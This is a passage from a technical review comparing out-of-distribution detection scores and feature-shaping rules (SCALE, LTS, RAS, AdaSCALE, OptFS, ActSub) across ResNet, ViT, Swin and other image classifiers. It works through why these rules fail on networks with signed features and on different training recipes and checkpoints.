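| EfficientNet-B1 | 79.47 | 66.60 | 39.5 | 17.1 | 22.3 |

The energy score's share of the drop ranges from about a fifth on BEiTv2-B to all of it on ConvNeXt-B. Two of the three largest declines in the energy score are on convolutional networks, so self-attention isn't necessary for the decline. These shares only divide the drop arithmetically, though. Shaping might have added or removed a different amount if the energy score had not declined, because a weak base score leaves more room for improvement.

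Detection with the maximum softmax probability stays within three points of its ResNet-50 result on all seven networks. The networks' logits therefore still separate familiar from unfamiliar pictures, but much of that separation is lost in the energy score.

### Why energy falls while softmax holds up

The energy score equals the largest logit minus the logarithm of the maximum softmax probability. That logarithm is close to zero for a confident prediction and negative for an unsure one, so subtracting it raises the scores of unsure predictions, which should score low. The energy score's AUROC is below that of the largest logit alone by only 0.3 points on ResNet-50, but by 5.0 points on ViT-B/16 and 16.2 on ConvNeXt-B.

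The size of the logits could explain the difference. Suppose a classifier with 1,000 classes gives one class a logit of m and every other class zero:

| Largest logit m | Maximum softmax probability | Energy score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| 3 | 0.020 | 6.93 |
| 6 | 0.288 | 7.25 |
| 9 | 0.890 | 9.12 |
| 15 | 1.000 | 15.00 |

Between m = 0 and m = 6, the softmax probability rises almost 300-fold, while the energy score changes by only a third of a point. Unlike the softmax probability, the energy score also depends on the overall level of the logits. Variation of even half a point in that level between pictures can hide the differences in the first three rows. Such variation would matter less for the ResNet-50 of Guglielmo and Masana, because its average energy scores on ImageNet and iNaturalist were almost six points apart.

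A network with small logits should therefore do best with the maximum softmax probability, worse with the largest logit and worst with the energy score. Kim and colleagues found this order on all seven signed networks. On their three rectified networks, the softmax probability came last. Small logits could explain this pattern, but confirming that would require measuring the networks' logits.

### How training shrinks the logits

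The ordinary training loss keeps falling as the gap between the true class's logit and the others grows. Label smoothing, a common way to improve accuracy, makes the loss lowest at a finite gap. It takes a share α of the target probability from the true class and spreads it evenly over all C classes. With α = 0.1 and C = 1,000, the loss is lowest when the true class gets a probability of 0.9001 and every other class gets 0.0001. The logit gap is then log(9001), or about 9.1, and a larger gap increases the loss.

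Label smoothing also affects right and wrong predictions differently, as Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) showed in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* by analysing the gradients of the loss. Smoothing adds α(1 − 1/C) to the gradient for the true class's logit and subtracts α/C from the gradient for each other logit. Because training moves logits against the gradient, smoothing pushes the largest logit down with a strength of 0.0999 in the example above if it belongs to the true class, and up with a strength of 0.0001 if it belongs to a wrong class. Xia and colleagues found that this consistently made wrong predictions harder to reject across several large tasks and network designs.

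They did not study OOD inputs. The argument carries over if smoothing lowers the largest logit more for familiar pictures, which the network learns to classify correctly, than for unfamiliar ones. But training never includes unfamiliar pictures, so only a test can show how smoothing affects their logits.

### One ResNet-50, 56 training recipes

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, ran such a test on a fixed architecture. They ran 21 detectors on each of 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet in different ways. The OOD images came from the five OpenOOD collections, two sets of simple greyscale images (handwritten digits and clothing) and a set of synthetic images.

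Four of the recipes form a progression, starting with the original ResNet-50 recipe as the baseline. MixUp blends pairs of training pictures and their labels. CutMix pastes part of one picture onto another and mixes the labels to match. TorchVision 2, a newer recipe from the torchvision library, combines MixUp and CutMix with label smoothing and other regularisation. The table includes figures from the supplement to *One Model, Many Behaviors*, all in percent. The FPR95 columns use iNaturalist as the OOD data.

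| Recipe | Accuracy | Average AUROC, 21 detectors | FPR95, largest logit | FPR95, ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 76.19 | 89.07 | 30.62 | 16.75 |
| MixUp | 77.55 | 84.13 | 57.70 | 40.46 |
| CutMix | 78.62 | 79.65 | 70.93 | 58.51 |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.92 | 74.33 | 77.52 | 88.55 |

With TorchVision 2, ReAct did worse than the largest logit without clipping. All four networks have non-negative features and no self-attention, so a change of recipe alone can make a shaping rule fail. The baseline's features had 4.2 times the total variance of TorchVision 2's, and the share of features close to zero was more than a hundred times higher with TorchVision 2. The pattern ReAct relies on, in which OOD images produce uneven feature averages, changed gradually between the baseline and TorchVision 2.

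The calibration figures in the same supplement suggest that the logits shrank too. Calibration error, the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy, was 3.62 points for the baseline and 41.27 for TorchVision 2. The TorchVision 2 network is right 80.92% of the time, so it can be overconfident by at most about 19 points on average, and at least 22 of the 41 points must be underconfidence. If all 41 points are underconfidence, the average confidence is about 40%. That corresponds to a largest logit of 6.5 and an energy score of 7.42 in the example with 1,000 classes, only half a point above the score for uninformative logits.

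Higher accuracy does not itself cause the harm. Two other recipes, A2 and A1h in the timm library, reached almost the same accuracy (79.86% and 80.15%), but their average AUROCs were 86.74% and 75.69%. AugMix, which alters training images without mixing their labels, slightly improved both accuracy and detection over the baseline. Among networks at least as accurate as the baseline, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was only −0.08.

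An earlier experiment gave a different result for one of these recipes. *CutMix* (2019), which introduced the method, reports that on the convolutional network PyramidNet-200, MixUp made the maximum softmax probability a much worse OOD detector but CutMix made it a better one. The OOD data included plain noise, and the test covered only one score. A recipe can evidently harm OOD detection for some combinations of network, score and test images and improve it for others.

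Krumpl and colleagues found that the pairing of network and detector explained 21% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 10% for the network alone and 7% for the detector alone. SCALE had the best average rank over the 56 networks, but its results fell markedly on networks with high accuracy.

These findings complicate the usual comparison between ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, which probably changes the training recipe as well as the architecture. The standard benchmark's ResNet-50 is as accurate as one trained with the original recipe, while its ViT-B/16 is about five points more accurate. Researchers developed most shaping rules on ResNets trained with that older recipe.

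### Two checkpoints of Swin-B

On Swin-B, Yang and colleagues report average AUROCs for the energy score and SCALE that are both at least 19 points higher than those Kim and colleagues report. The studies used different test images, settings and checkpoints (sets of trained weights).

The test images explain almost none of the gap. Yang and colleagues used eight OOD collections, which include all five used by Kim and colleagues. Averaging over only the shared five gives the following AUROCs, in percent:

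| Score on Swin-B | Kim and colleagues | Yang and colleagues, same five collections |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 79.33 | 86.4 |
| Largest logit | 72.15 | 87.1 |
| Energy | 64.20 | 86.2 |
| ReAct | 81.47 | 88.3 |
| SCALE | 63.58 | 86.9 |

The gap for the energy score grows from 20 points to 22. On ResNet-50, the same calculation gives 82.9% and 83.7%, so the two studies measure the energy score in much the same way.

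Hyperparameter settings can't explain the gap either, because the energy score has nothing to tune when its temperature is fixed at 1. They may affect SCALE a little. On ResNet-50, SCALE reaches 87.0% on the five collections in one study and 90.24% in the other, possibly because the studies used different percentiles.

The remaining explanations are the weights or possibly the way the studies prepared the images. Yang and colleagues used a checkpoint that Microsoft published on Hugging Face, while Kim and colleagues took theirs from torchvision where available. All the scores in the table lie within 2.1 points of one another with the Microsoft checkpoint, but energy is 15 points below the softmax probability with Kim and colleagues' checkpoint. Two other studies, one by Regmi and one by Zhao and colleagues, also found AUROCs of 60% to 64% for the energy score on Swin-B, so Yang and colleagues'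 higher result is the unusual one.

The two checkpoints may have been trained on different data. Kim and colleagues state that all their networks were trained only on ImageNet-1K, but Yang and colleagues name their Swin checkpoint without describing its training.

### DeiT3-B and BEiTv2-B

DeiT3-B and BEiTv2-B are both ViT-family networks that use patches of 16 by 16 pixels and were trained only on ImageNet-1K. DeiT3-B learned from labels throughout, while BEiTv2-B first learned to predict masked parts of images and then trained on the labels. Their AUROCs with the energy score differ by only one point, but SCALE raises DeiT3-B's AUROC by 2.8 points and lowers BEiTv2-B's by 11.9.

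On most of the test collections, SCALE raises AUROC for DeiT3-B and lowers it for BEiTv2-B. On OpenImage-O, DeiT3-B gains 5.6 points and BEiTv2-B loses 17.3. On iNaturalist, the gain is 2.7 points and the loss is 14.6. SSB-hard is the exception, since SCALE lowers AUROC for both networks there.

A good base score therefore doesn't guarantee that shaping will work. SCALE can also improve on the energy score and still not be a good choice. On DeiT3-B, the maximum softmax probability without any shaping beats SCALE by 2.5 points. The two designs also differ in some details, so the change in SCALE's effect can't be attributed to training alone.

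### Pretraining on more pictures

Some vision transformers do very well with scores computed from logits. In *How to train your ViT for OOD Detection*, Müller and Hein (2024) tested 296 ViTs with different training histories. Of these, 222 were trained on ImageNet-1K alone or on the larger ImageNet-21K first, with varying amounts of augmentation and regularisation. The rest started from CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions. All were trained last on the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

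With the largest logit as the score, the 54 ViT-B/16 networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K had AUROCs between 87.1% and 91.5% on NINCO, the hand-checked near-OOD collection. The ResNet-50 of Kim and colleagues reached 80.41% with the same score, almost seven points below the weakest of these transformers.

ReAct also worked on these networks. Müller and Hein set its ceiling to clip only 1% of the training features. For networks pretrained with one light augmentation setting and no dropout, ReAct's FPR95 on NINCO was 34% to 37%, compared with 43% to 46% for the largest logit. Among the methods that use the features directly, only ReAct worked reasonably well on the CLIP-based networks.

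*ViM* (2022) had already reported near-maximum scores for a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21K. The transformer beat a convolutional network on most OOD collections, but not on textures. Results from networks with this pretraining need some caution, because SSB-hard consists of ImageNet-21K categories, which the networks may have learned as labelled classes. Krumpl and colleagues excluded networks with extra training data for this reason. However, exposure to the test categories can't easily explain the whole Swin-B gap, which is 20 points on SSB-hard and 27 on iNaturalist.

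For ViTs trained only on ImageNet-1K, Müller and Hein found that stronger augmentation improved both accuracy and detection with the largest logit, and the two had a correlation of 0.88 on NINCO. The ResNet-50 results, which seem to contradict this, also showed detection improving with accuracy up to the level of the original recipe. A ViT trained on ImageNet-1K alone with little augmentation tends to overfit, so these networks may still be in the range where detection improves with accuracy.

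### What "transformer" can mean as a cause

The supplement to *One Model, Many Behaviors* adds four ViT-B/16 networks, all trained only on ImageNet-1K but each with a different recipe. They classified images more accurately than most of the ResNets but were no better at detection on average. Shaping methods lost a lot of detection accuracy on them, while detectors based on distances between features lost less. This confirms the pattern on several ViTs, but it can't separate the effect of architecture from that of recipe, because the experiment doesn't pair each ViT with a ResNet trained in the same way.

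The usual transformer design has a LayerNorm just before the head, which produces signed features that break the scaling factor whatever the training recipe. No experiment here isolates an effect of self-attention, and the energy score falls further on ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, than on any of the transformers. How far the energy score falls also depends heavily on the checkpoint, as the two versions of Swin-B show. Measuring what the architecture adds would require training a ResNet and a ViT on the same data with the same recipe, then running the same detectors on both.

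## Shaping rules rebuilt for signed features

The base score and the training recipe explain part of SCALE's drop in performance on ViT-B/16. The rest comes from negative features, which distort the scaling factor r. A different formula can correct this distortion without retraining. Since 2024, researchers have published several shaping rules for signed features, some of which correct r while others replace it.

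### Leaving negative features out: LTS

In *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic (2024) proposed LTS, a method related to SCALE that scales the logits instead of the features. On networks with signed features, LTS sets the negative values to zero in a copy of the feature vector, computes r from that copy, and multiplies the original logits by r². The head still receives the original features, so the predicted class stays the same. LTS needs no training images. Its only setting is the share of features in the top group, for which Djurisic and colleagues recommend 5%.

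When r is large, squaring it scales less aggressively than SCALE's exponential. For normally distributed features centred on zero, r is 3.9 after the ReLU step with a top group of 5%. LTS squares this and multiplies the logits by 15, whereas exp(r) would be 48. The choice between squaring and the exponential matters little on ViT-B/16, where Kim and colleagues measured an AUROC of 79.35% for LTS and 78.73% for SCALE with the same ReLU step. On their other six signed networks, the two methods differed by at most three points.

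The ReLU step in *Logit Scaling* is easy to miss because it appears only in an appendix, which adds it for ViT, Swin and MLP-Mixer. Without ReLU, squaring would also remove the sign of r. For example, 0.22 and −0.33 would become 0.05 and 0.11, which reverses their order.

Djurisic and colleagues tested ViT-B/16 on iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures. LTS reached an AUROC of 83.12%, the same as the maximum softmax probability and higher than the energy score (74.31%) and SCALE (64.08%). LTS beat the maximum softmax probability only on FPR95, at 57.31% against 61.74%. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern on the OpenOOD collections, where LTS was about a point worse than the maximum softmax probability on AUROC and about three points better on FPR95.

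On the larger ViT-L/16, LTS's AUROC fell to 75.33%, more than six points below that of the maximum softmax probability, the oldest baseline. LTS therefore recovers the performance lost with SCALE, but it does not improve on that baseline's AUROC on these two transformers.

LTS can also be combined with ReAct. The combined method computes r from the unclipped features, clips them, and then scales the logits computed from the clipped features. On ViT-B/16 this gave 84.24%, about one percentage point more than LTS alone.

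### Counting negative features by size

Setting negative features to zero discards about half of a feature vector centred on zero. Kim and colleagues keep these features and count them by their absolute values:

r_abs = Σ |z_i| / (sum of the largest |z_i|).

The percentile now applies to the absolute values too, so a feature of −5 can belong to the top group. The limits on r_abs are the same as those on r for a ResNet, so r_abs is never below 1. On networks with rectified features, r_abs equals r, so SCALE is unchanged.

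The table applies the three formulas to the two invented vectors that showed how cancellation works, with two features in the top group.

| Features | r, signed | r, after ReLU | r_abs | exp(r_abs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 4, 1, 0, −1, −2, −2, −3) | 0.22 | 1.11 | 2.00 | 7.4 |
| (5, 4, −1, −1, −2, −3, −3, −2) | −0.33 | 1.00 | 2.33 | 10.3 |

The second vector's response is spread more evenly, and only r_abs gives it the larger multiplier. The ReLU brings the two multipliers close together, but the first vector still wrongly gets the larger one.

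The correction also suits the heavy tails that Kim and colleagues found in OOD features. When the top group holds the largest 15% of absolute values, r_abs is 2.82 for the normal distribution compared earlier and 2.30 for the heavier-tailed Laplace distribution, which gives multipliers of 16.7 and 10.0. The picture with heavier tails therefore gets the smaller multiplier, as intended in SCALE.

### Subtracting, ignoring or adding negative values

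Comparing the three formulas tests whether cancellation causes SCALE's drop in performance. The original r subtracts the magnitude of the negative features from the total, the ReLU version ignores it, and r_abs adds it, while the trained network, test images and base score stay the same. If cancellation is the cause, AUROC should rise from the original r to the ReLU version, and again to r_abs.

The table gives the average AUROC, in percent, that Kim and colleagues measured over the five OpenOOD collections. The largest logit is again the baseline for judging how much useful information r adds.

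| Network | Largest logit alone | SCALE, signed r | SCALE, r after ReLU | SCALE, r_abs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 77.08 | 68.31 | 78.73 | 81.59 |
| Swin-B | 72.15 | 63.58 | 76.06 | 77.51 |
| SwinV2-B | 78.12 | 51.24 | 76.72 | 81.05 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 73.80 | 64.32 | 79.62 | 81.45 |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 74.38 | 50.79 | 67.30 | 80.89 |
| BEiTv2-B | 81.51 | 66.84 | 75.38 | 81.17 |
| DeiT3-B | 81.49 | 80.49 | 80.19 | 80.49 |

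On six of the seven networks, AUROC rises at both steps. This is the most direct evidence that cancellation causes SCALE's failure on signed features. On ViT-B/16, r_abs adds 4.5 points to the largest logit, not far from the 6.2 points that r adds on ResNet-50. The correction recovers 13.3 of the 21.9 points that SCALE loses between the two networks. The remaining 8.7 points are fewer than the 11.7 that the energy score itself loses.

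Most of the gain on ViT-B/16 comes from the ReLU, and the absolute values add only another 2.9 points. This may be because the features are symmetric. If positive and negative values follow the same distribution, r after a ReLU with a top group of 7.5% equals r_abs with a top group of 15%, so tuning the percentile can make up for most of what the ReLU discards. The remaining advantage of r_abs would be lower noise, because it uses twice as many features.

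On EfficientNet-B1, replacing the ReLU with absolute values adds 13.6 points, even though this network lacks the heavy negative tail that motivated r_abs. This may be because familiar pictures have more small negative values, relative to their top features, than unfamiliar ones. Subtracting the magnitudes of these values would then lower the multiplier most for familiar pictures, and adding them would raise it most.

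DeiT3-B is the exception. Its average AUROC is 80.49% with both the original r and r_abs, although r_abs raised AUROC from 66.36% to 69.18% on SSB-hard and lowered it from 85.77% to 82.25% on Textures. When Kim and colleagues plotted r_abs for this network, familiar and unfamiliar pictures looked less separate than before. They attribute this to irregularities in how often very large feature values occur.

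On BEiTv2-B, r_abs was almost the same for familiar and unfamiliar pictures, so the 14-point gain there probably came from removing a harmful factor rather than adding a useful one. On both networks, corrected SCALE performs slightly worse than the largest logit alone.

Kim and colleagues corrected only the scaling factor. They did not test ASH with features ranked by absolute value. That ranking would keep large negative features and might prevent some of the damage from pruning.

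### Penalising contributions that lower the logit

r_abs ignores the classification head, so it treats a large feature the same whether it supports the predicted class or counts against it. Kim and colleagues therefore added a penalty based on the share of contributions that lower the largest logit, which tends to be higher for OOD pictures. They call this share the anti-coherence. If C_p is the total of the contributions that raise the logit and C_n is the total size of those that lower it, the logit is C_p − C_n, apart from the bias, and the anti-coherence is

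A = C_n / (C_p + C_n).

The scaling factor becomes r_abs − λA, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This multiplies SCALE's corrected factor by exp(−λA).

Suppose two images both have a largest logit of 8. The first reaches it with C_p = 10 and C_n = 2, so A = 0.17. The second reaches it with C_p = 16 and C_n = 8, so A = 0.33. With λ = 12, the penalty multiplies the first image's features by 0.135 and the second's by 0.018. If r_abs is the same for both, the first image's score is about seven times as high.

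Without a bias term, the largest logit divided by C_p + C_n equals 1 − 2A. A low A therefore means that the features have the same signs as the class weights, however large the features are. Neural collapse theory predicts this agreement for in-distribution images.

On ViT-B/16, the penalty raised AUROC from 81.59% to 82.92% but worsened FPR95 from 61.10% to 63.18%. On the other six signed networks, it raised AUROC by 1.6 to 5.8 points and lowered FPR95. The gain on DeiT3-B was 3.0 points, which brought AUROC just above that of the maximum softmax probability. On the three rectified networks trained on ImageNet, AUROC gained at most 0.6 points.

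The penalty can still matter when all features are non-negative, because the class weights have both signs. On the ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the full method reached 91.62%, compared with 86.21% for SCALE and 89.64% for the energy score. On CIFAR-100, however, it scored 79.38%, below SCALE's 80.64%.

Kim and colleagues describe the method as needing no training data, which is true of the score itself, but they chose the percentile and λ using validation images that include OOD examples. A user without such examples would have to guess both. For ViT-B/16, they selected a percentile of 95 and λ = 12, the highest values in their search. The exact λ may not matter much, since AUROC changed only gradually at high values of λ on this network.

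### Replacing every feature by its rank: RAS

Ranked Activation Shift (RAS), from Guglielmo and Masana, drops the scaling factor. It gives every picture the same set of feature values and changes only which feature receives which value. The method has a setup stage and a test stage:

1. For each of a set of ID pictures, sort the features from largest to smallest.
2. Average the sorted vectors rank by rank. The result is a reference profile with one value per rank.
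3. For a new picture, find the rank of each feature and replace the feature with the profile's value at that rank.
4. Pass the new vector to the head and compute the energy score.

Suppose the setup uses two pictures with features (5, 1, −2, −4) and (−3, 3, 1, −1). Sorting each from largest to smallest gives (5, 1, −2, −4) and (3, 1, −1, −3), and averaging these position by position gives the profile (4, 1, −1.5, −3.5). A new picture has the features (0, 9, −8, −1). Replacing each feature with the profile value of the same rank turns 9 into 4, 0 into 1, −1 into −1.5, and −8 into −3.5, so the head receives (1, 4, −3.5, −1.5).

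RAS limits extreme values at both ends, while ReAct limits only the positive ones. It also keeps the lowest features negative, so they can still raise the score of a class that gives them negative weights. Because every picture ends up with the same values, any scaling factor computed from those values would also be the same for every picture.

RAS keeps only the order of an image's features and discards their sizes. On ViT-B/16, it reached an AUROC of 81.48%, up from 72.35% for the energy score on the original features, while accuracy stayed at 81.14%. It also raised AUROC on the convolutional ConvNeXt-B, from 59.36% to 84.86%. On ResNet-50, it reached 86.55%, almost four points below SCALE, so the discarded sizes are useful there.

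Guglielmo and Masana state that RAS beats every method they compared except on ResNet-50. Their FPR95 figures support this, but their AUROC figures don't fully support it. ReAct scored higher than RAS on EfficientNet-B0 (84.27% against 83.78%), as did both ASH-S and SCALE on ImageNet-200. The comparison still puts RAS at a disadvantage, because it has no settings to tune and the other methods used settings chosen on OOD images.

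To find out why RAS works, Guglielmo and Masana split it into two halves, one that only lowers features above the profile and one that only raises features below it. On ResNet-50, each half added about two points of AUROC on average, and the full method added 2.9. The gap between the average energy scores of ImageNet and iNaturalist pictures barely changed, from 5.8 to 5.7. But the standard deviation of the scores fell from 4.38 to 3.12 for ImageNet and from 1.77 to 1.28 for iNaturalist, so the two groups overlapped less. They ran this analysis only on networks with rectified features, so the findings may not apply to ViT-B/16.

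The benefit also depends on the base score. On ResNet-50, RAS lowered the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability from 81.55% to 80.82%. Part of RAS's gain may therefore come from correcting weaknesses in the energy score.

Sorting in RAS adds about 6% to the processing time, and a small number of unlabelled ID images is enough to build a profile that improves on the energy score.

### Adapting the scaling to each picture: AdaSCALE

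SCALE uses the same percentile for every image. AdaSCALE, from Regmi, uses a higher percentile for images that seem familiar and a lower one for those that seem unfamiliar. With non-negative features, a higher percentile means a larger r, so familiar images get a bigger boost.

AdaSCALE estimates how familiar an image is by altering it slightly and measuring how much the strongest features change. It computes how sensitive the predicted class's logit is to each pixel value, shifts the least sensitive 5% of those values by a small amount, and runs the network again. Regmi found that the strongest features change much more for OOD images than for ID images.

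AdaSCALE adds up the movement of the top 1% of features, multiplies it by 10, and adds a smaller correction based on the sizes of the top features after the change. It then compares the result with those of some ID pictures. If F is the share of ID pictures with an equal or lower result, the percentile is

p = p_min + (1 − F) · (p_max − p_min).

With limits of 60 and 85, for example, a stable picture with F = 0.2 gets the 80th percentile and an unstable one with F = 0.9 gets the 62.5th. There are two versions: AdaSCALE-A multiplies the features by exp(r), as SCALE does, and AdaSCALE-L multiplies the logits by r², as LTS does.

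Most of the method's performance comes from moving the features. On ResNet-50, this step alone gave a near-OOD AUROC of 78.14%, compared with 74.00% for the correction alone and 78.98% for the two combined. Ten ID pictures were enough for the comparison step, scoring only half a point lower than 5,000. The main computational burden is finding the sensitivities, which requires a backward pass through the network, followed by a second forward pass. Guglielmo and Masana found that ODIN, an older detector that also needs a backward pass, took almost five times as long as the energy score.

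Studies disagree about how well AdaSCALE works on ViT-B/16. Guglielmo and Masana report average AUROCs of 82.43% for AdaSCALE-A and 82.39% for AdaSCALE-L, while Kim and colleagues report 78.62% and 75.87%. Regmi's own figures for AdaSCALE-A, 73.14% on near-OOD and 86.83% on far-OOD, average about 81% when weighted the same way, though the far-OOD set also includes Places.

The two 2026 studies agree to within half a point on both the energy score and SCALE, so the test images and the network are unlikely to explain their disagreement on AdaSCALE. The settings are a more likely cause. Kim and colleagues tuned only p_max and fixed most of the others at the values that had worked best on ResNet-50. Their AdaSCALE results are also lower on ResNet-50, at 88.85% against 91.62% for AdaSCALE-A, so the disagreement isn't specific to transformers.

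The algorithm in the 2025 paper still computes r from signed sums. If a picture's features have a negative sum, raising the percentile above 60 makes r more negative, and a familiar picture gets a smaller multiplier instead of a larger one. The published algorithm therefore doesn't fully explain why AdaSCALE does well on ViT-B/16.

### Fitting the shaping function to data: OptFS

The rules described so far fix the form of the shaping function in advance, whereas OptFS, from Zhao and colleagues, derives it from training images. OptFS builds on their method for measuring how much each interval of feature values contributes to the largest logit. It uses only the ID contributions because a detector in practice has no OOD images for comparison.

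With K intervals and average ID contributions I_1, …, I_K, the multiplier for interval k is

θ_k = √K · I_k / √(I_1² + … + I_K²).

If three intervals contribute 3, 0 and 4 on average, their multipliers are 1.04, 0 and 1.39. The method multiplies each feature of a new image by the multiplier for its interval, and sets values below the 0.1st or above the 99.9th percentile of the training features to zero. In Kim and colleagues' implementation, the score is the originally predicted class's logit, recomputed from these reshaped features without the class's bias.

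OptFS handles negative features without a special step. If strongly negative values are usually multiplied by negative weights on ID images, their interval makes a positive contribution and keeps a positive multiplier, whereas ASH would remove those values.

Kim and colleagues measured an AUROC of 82.25% for OptFS on ViT-B/16. That is 10.2 points above the energy score but only 5.2 above the largest logit, which is the fairer comparison because OptFS doesn't use the energy score. Djurisic and colleagues tested on different OOD images, where two versions of OptFS reached AUROCs of 85.8% and 85.6%, compared with 83.1% for LTS. However, LTS had the lower FPR95, at 57.3% against 62.0% for the better version of OptFS.

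### How the repaired rules compare on ViT-B/16

The table shows average AUROCs, in percent, on the five OpenOOD collections. All the shaping rules except RAS have settings to tune in addition to the inputs listed.

| Method | Needs besides the trained network | Kim and colleagues | Guglielmo and Masana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score alone | nothing | 72.05 | 72.35 |
| Maximum softmax probability | nothing | 80.62 | – |
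| SCALE | nothing | 68.31 | 68.64 |
| LTS | nothing | 79.35 | – |
| SCALE with r_abs | nothing | 81.59 | – |
| SCALE with r_abs and anti-coherence | nothing | 82.92 | – |
| RAS | a few unlabelled ID pictures | – | 81.48 |
| AdaSCALE-A | a backward pass and a few ID pictures | 78.62 | 82.43 |
| OptFS | ID training pictures | 82.25 | – |

Although these rules work quite differently, they all score between about 79% and 83%. All far outperform SCALE, but none beats the maximum softmax probability by more than 2.3 points in the same study. On ResNet-50, SCALE beats that baseline by nine points.

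The repaired rules also share a weakness on near-OOD images. On SSB-hard with ViT-B/16, the maximum softmax probability scored 69.03%, ahead of AdaSCALE-A (68.03%), OptFS (66.18%) and the anti-coherence method (65.10%). The maximum softmax probability also beat the anti-coherence method on SSB-hard with all seven signed networks. Kim and colleagues list SSB-hard among their method's limitations.

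Two other recent methods, Catalyst and DAVIS, can't run on ViT-B/16 in their published form. They use statistics that average pooling would otherwise discard, such as the maximum and standard deviation of each channel across the positions of a feature map. ViT-B/16 has no such pooling step, so Kim and colleagues left both methods out of their comparison. DAVIS does extend to Swin and ConvNeXt, which have this step.

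Detectors that measure distances between features still outperform the anti-coherence method on signed networks. The Mahalanobis detector scores an image by its distance to the nearest class average, adjusted for how the features vary together. In tests by Kim and colleagues, it reached 86.77% on ViT-B/16, almost four points above the anti-coherence method. CADRef, which compares an image's features with the average for its predicted class, reached 86.24%. On each of the seven signed networks, the best distance-based detector led the anti-coherence method by 1.7 to 4.0 points.

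On ResNet-50 the order is reversed. The Mahalanobis detector scores only 66.58%, while the anti-coherence method scores 90.65%, higher than all the distance-based detectors. Kim and colleagues suggest that the performance of a rule using one picture's features and the class weights may be limited on signed networks, because the rule doesn't use the class averages that distance-based detectors estimate from training data.

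## ActSub: shaping or entropy on the decisive part of the features

Every repaired rule in the previous section works on the whole feature vector. ActSub, from Zöngür and colleagues, splits the vector into two parts according to how strongly each affects the logits. It applies SCALE or another score to the part with the stronger effect, compares the other part with training images, and multiplies the two results. Zöngür and colleagues attribute the problem to interference from features that barely affect the logits, rather than to the cancellation of signs.

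### Splitting the features with the head's weights

Singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites the head's weight matrix W as

W = UΣVᵀ.

The columns v_1, v_2, … of V are perpendicular unit vectors in feature space, and the columns u_1, u_2, … of U are perpendicular unit vectors in logit space. Σ holds the non-negative singular values σ_1, σ_2, …, ordered from largest to smallest. Moving the features by one unit along v_i moves the logits by σ_i along u_i, so a direction with a large singular value affects the logits strongly and one with a singular value of zero has no effect.

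As an example, a head with two classes, three features and no biases could have the weight rows (2, −1, 0) and (−1, 2, 0). The features z = (5, 1, 2) then give the logits 9 and −3. The table splits the features and the logits along the three directions.

| Direction | Singular value | Part of z | Contribution to the logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 0) / √2 | 3 | (2, −2, 0) | (6, −6) |
| (1, 1, 0) / √2 | 1 | (3, 3, 0) | (3, 3) |
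| (0, 0, 1) | 0 | (0, 0, 2) | (0, 0) |

Only the first direction separates the classes. The second adds the same amount to both logits, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. The third doesn't change the logits, and all directions with this property make up the null space of W.

ResNet-50 has 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, so the null space of W contains at least 1,048 independent directions. Zöngür and colleagues also found that the smallest nonzero singular value corresponds almost exactly to the direction that shifts all logits equally. They report the same for many other networks and suggest that training keeps this singular value small because shifting all logits equally doesn't affect the loss.

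ActSub keeps the first k directions as the decisive component and assigns the rest to the insignificant component:

z_dec = V_k V_kᵀ z and z_ins = z − z_dec,

where V_k contains the first k columns of V. With k = 1, the example splits into (2, −2, 0) and (3, 3, 2). Yang and colleagues also split the features, but along the weight vector of the predicted class alone.

The decisive component of the example gives the logits 6 and −6. The gap is still 12, so the probabilities don't change, but the energy score drops from 9 to 6. A direction can therefore be insignificant for classification and still affect the energy score.

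ActSub chooses the k that makes the average lengths of the two components on training pictures as close as possible. The components are at right angles, so their squared lengths add up to the squared length of z, and equal lengths give each component half of that total. For the example vector, k = 1 gives lengths of 2.83 and 4.69, while k = 2 gives 5.10 and 2.00, so k = 1 is closer to an equal split.

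Zöngür and colleagues varied the ratio of the two lengths on ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2. Detection was best when the lengths were equal, and at that point adding more directions to the decisive component no longer improved classification. They did not repeat this test on a transformer.

### Two scores and their product

For the insignificant component, ActSub uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. It compares the new picture's z_ins with those of a random 10% of the training pictures, keeps the N most similar ones and averages their similarities. If the average is c, the score is

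S_ins = −log(1 − c).

The logarithm spreads out values that lie close together. An average similarity of 0.80 becomes 1.61, and 0.90 becomes 2.30.

For the decisive component, ActSub applies a shaping rule Φ, computes the logits using only the first k directions of W, and takes the energy score:

S_dec = log Σ_c exp([W_k Φ(z_dec)]_c).

Here W_k is the part of UΣVᵀ that belongs to those k directions. The default rule is SCALE, which multiplies z_dec by exp(r). The final score is

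S = S_ins^λ · S_dec,

where the exponent λ sets how much the similarity to training pictures counts. Suppose two pictures have the same S_dec and average similarities of 0.90 and 0.80. The more familiar one scores 1.2 times as high with λ = 0.5 and 2.05 times as high with λ = 2. With λ = 0, only the decisive component counts.

Zöngür and colleagues give two reasons why the insignificant component should help. First, training pulls features towards the directions that separate the classes, including the features of unfamiliar pictures, which then look familiar in the decisive component. Second, the loss gives no gradient along directions that leave the output unchanged. They therefore compare the insignificant component to the features of an untrained random network, which can still carry plenty of information about a picture. The comparison is loose because both components come from the same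 earlier layers, which training changes.

Much of the information seems to come from one direction, the one that shifts all logits equally. In an experiment on ResNet-50, Zöngür and colleagues split the features by how much they vary across training images instead of by their effect on the logits. The cosine score on the low-variance part had a far-OOD AUROC of 71.55%. When they put this direction in the low-variance part, the AUROC rose to 90.62%, close to the 92.74% of ActSub's own split.

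### How ignored directions can disturb shaping

The interference claim starts from the fact that two images can have identical logits but different features. Shaping rules act on individual features, so they may treat the two images differently.

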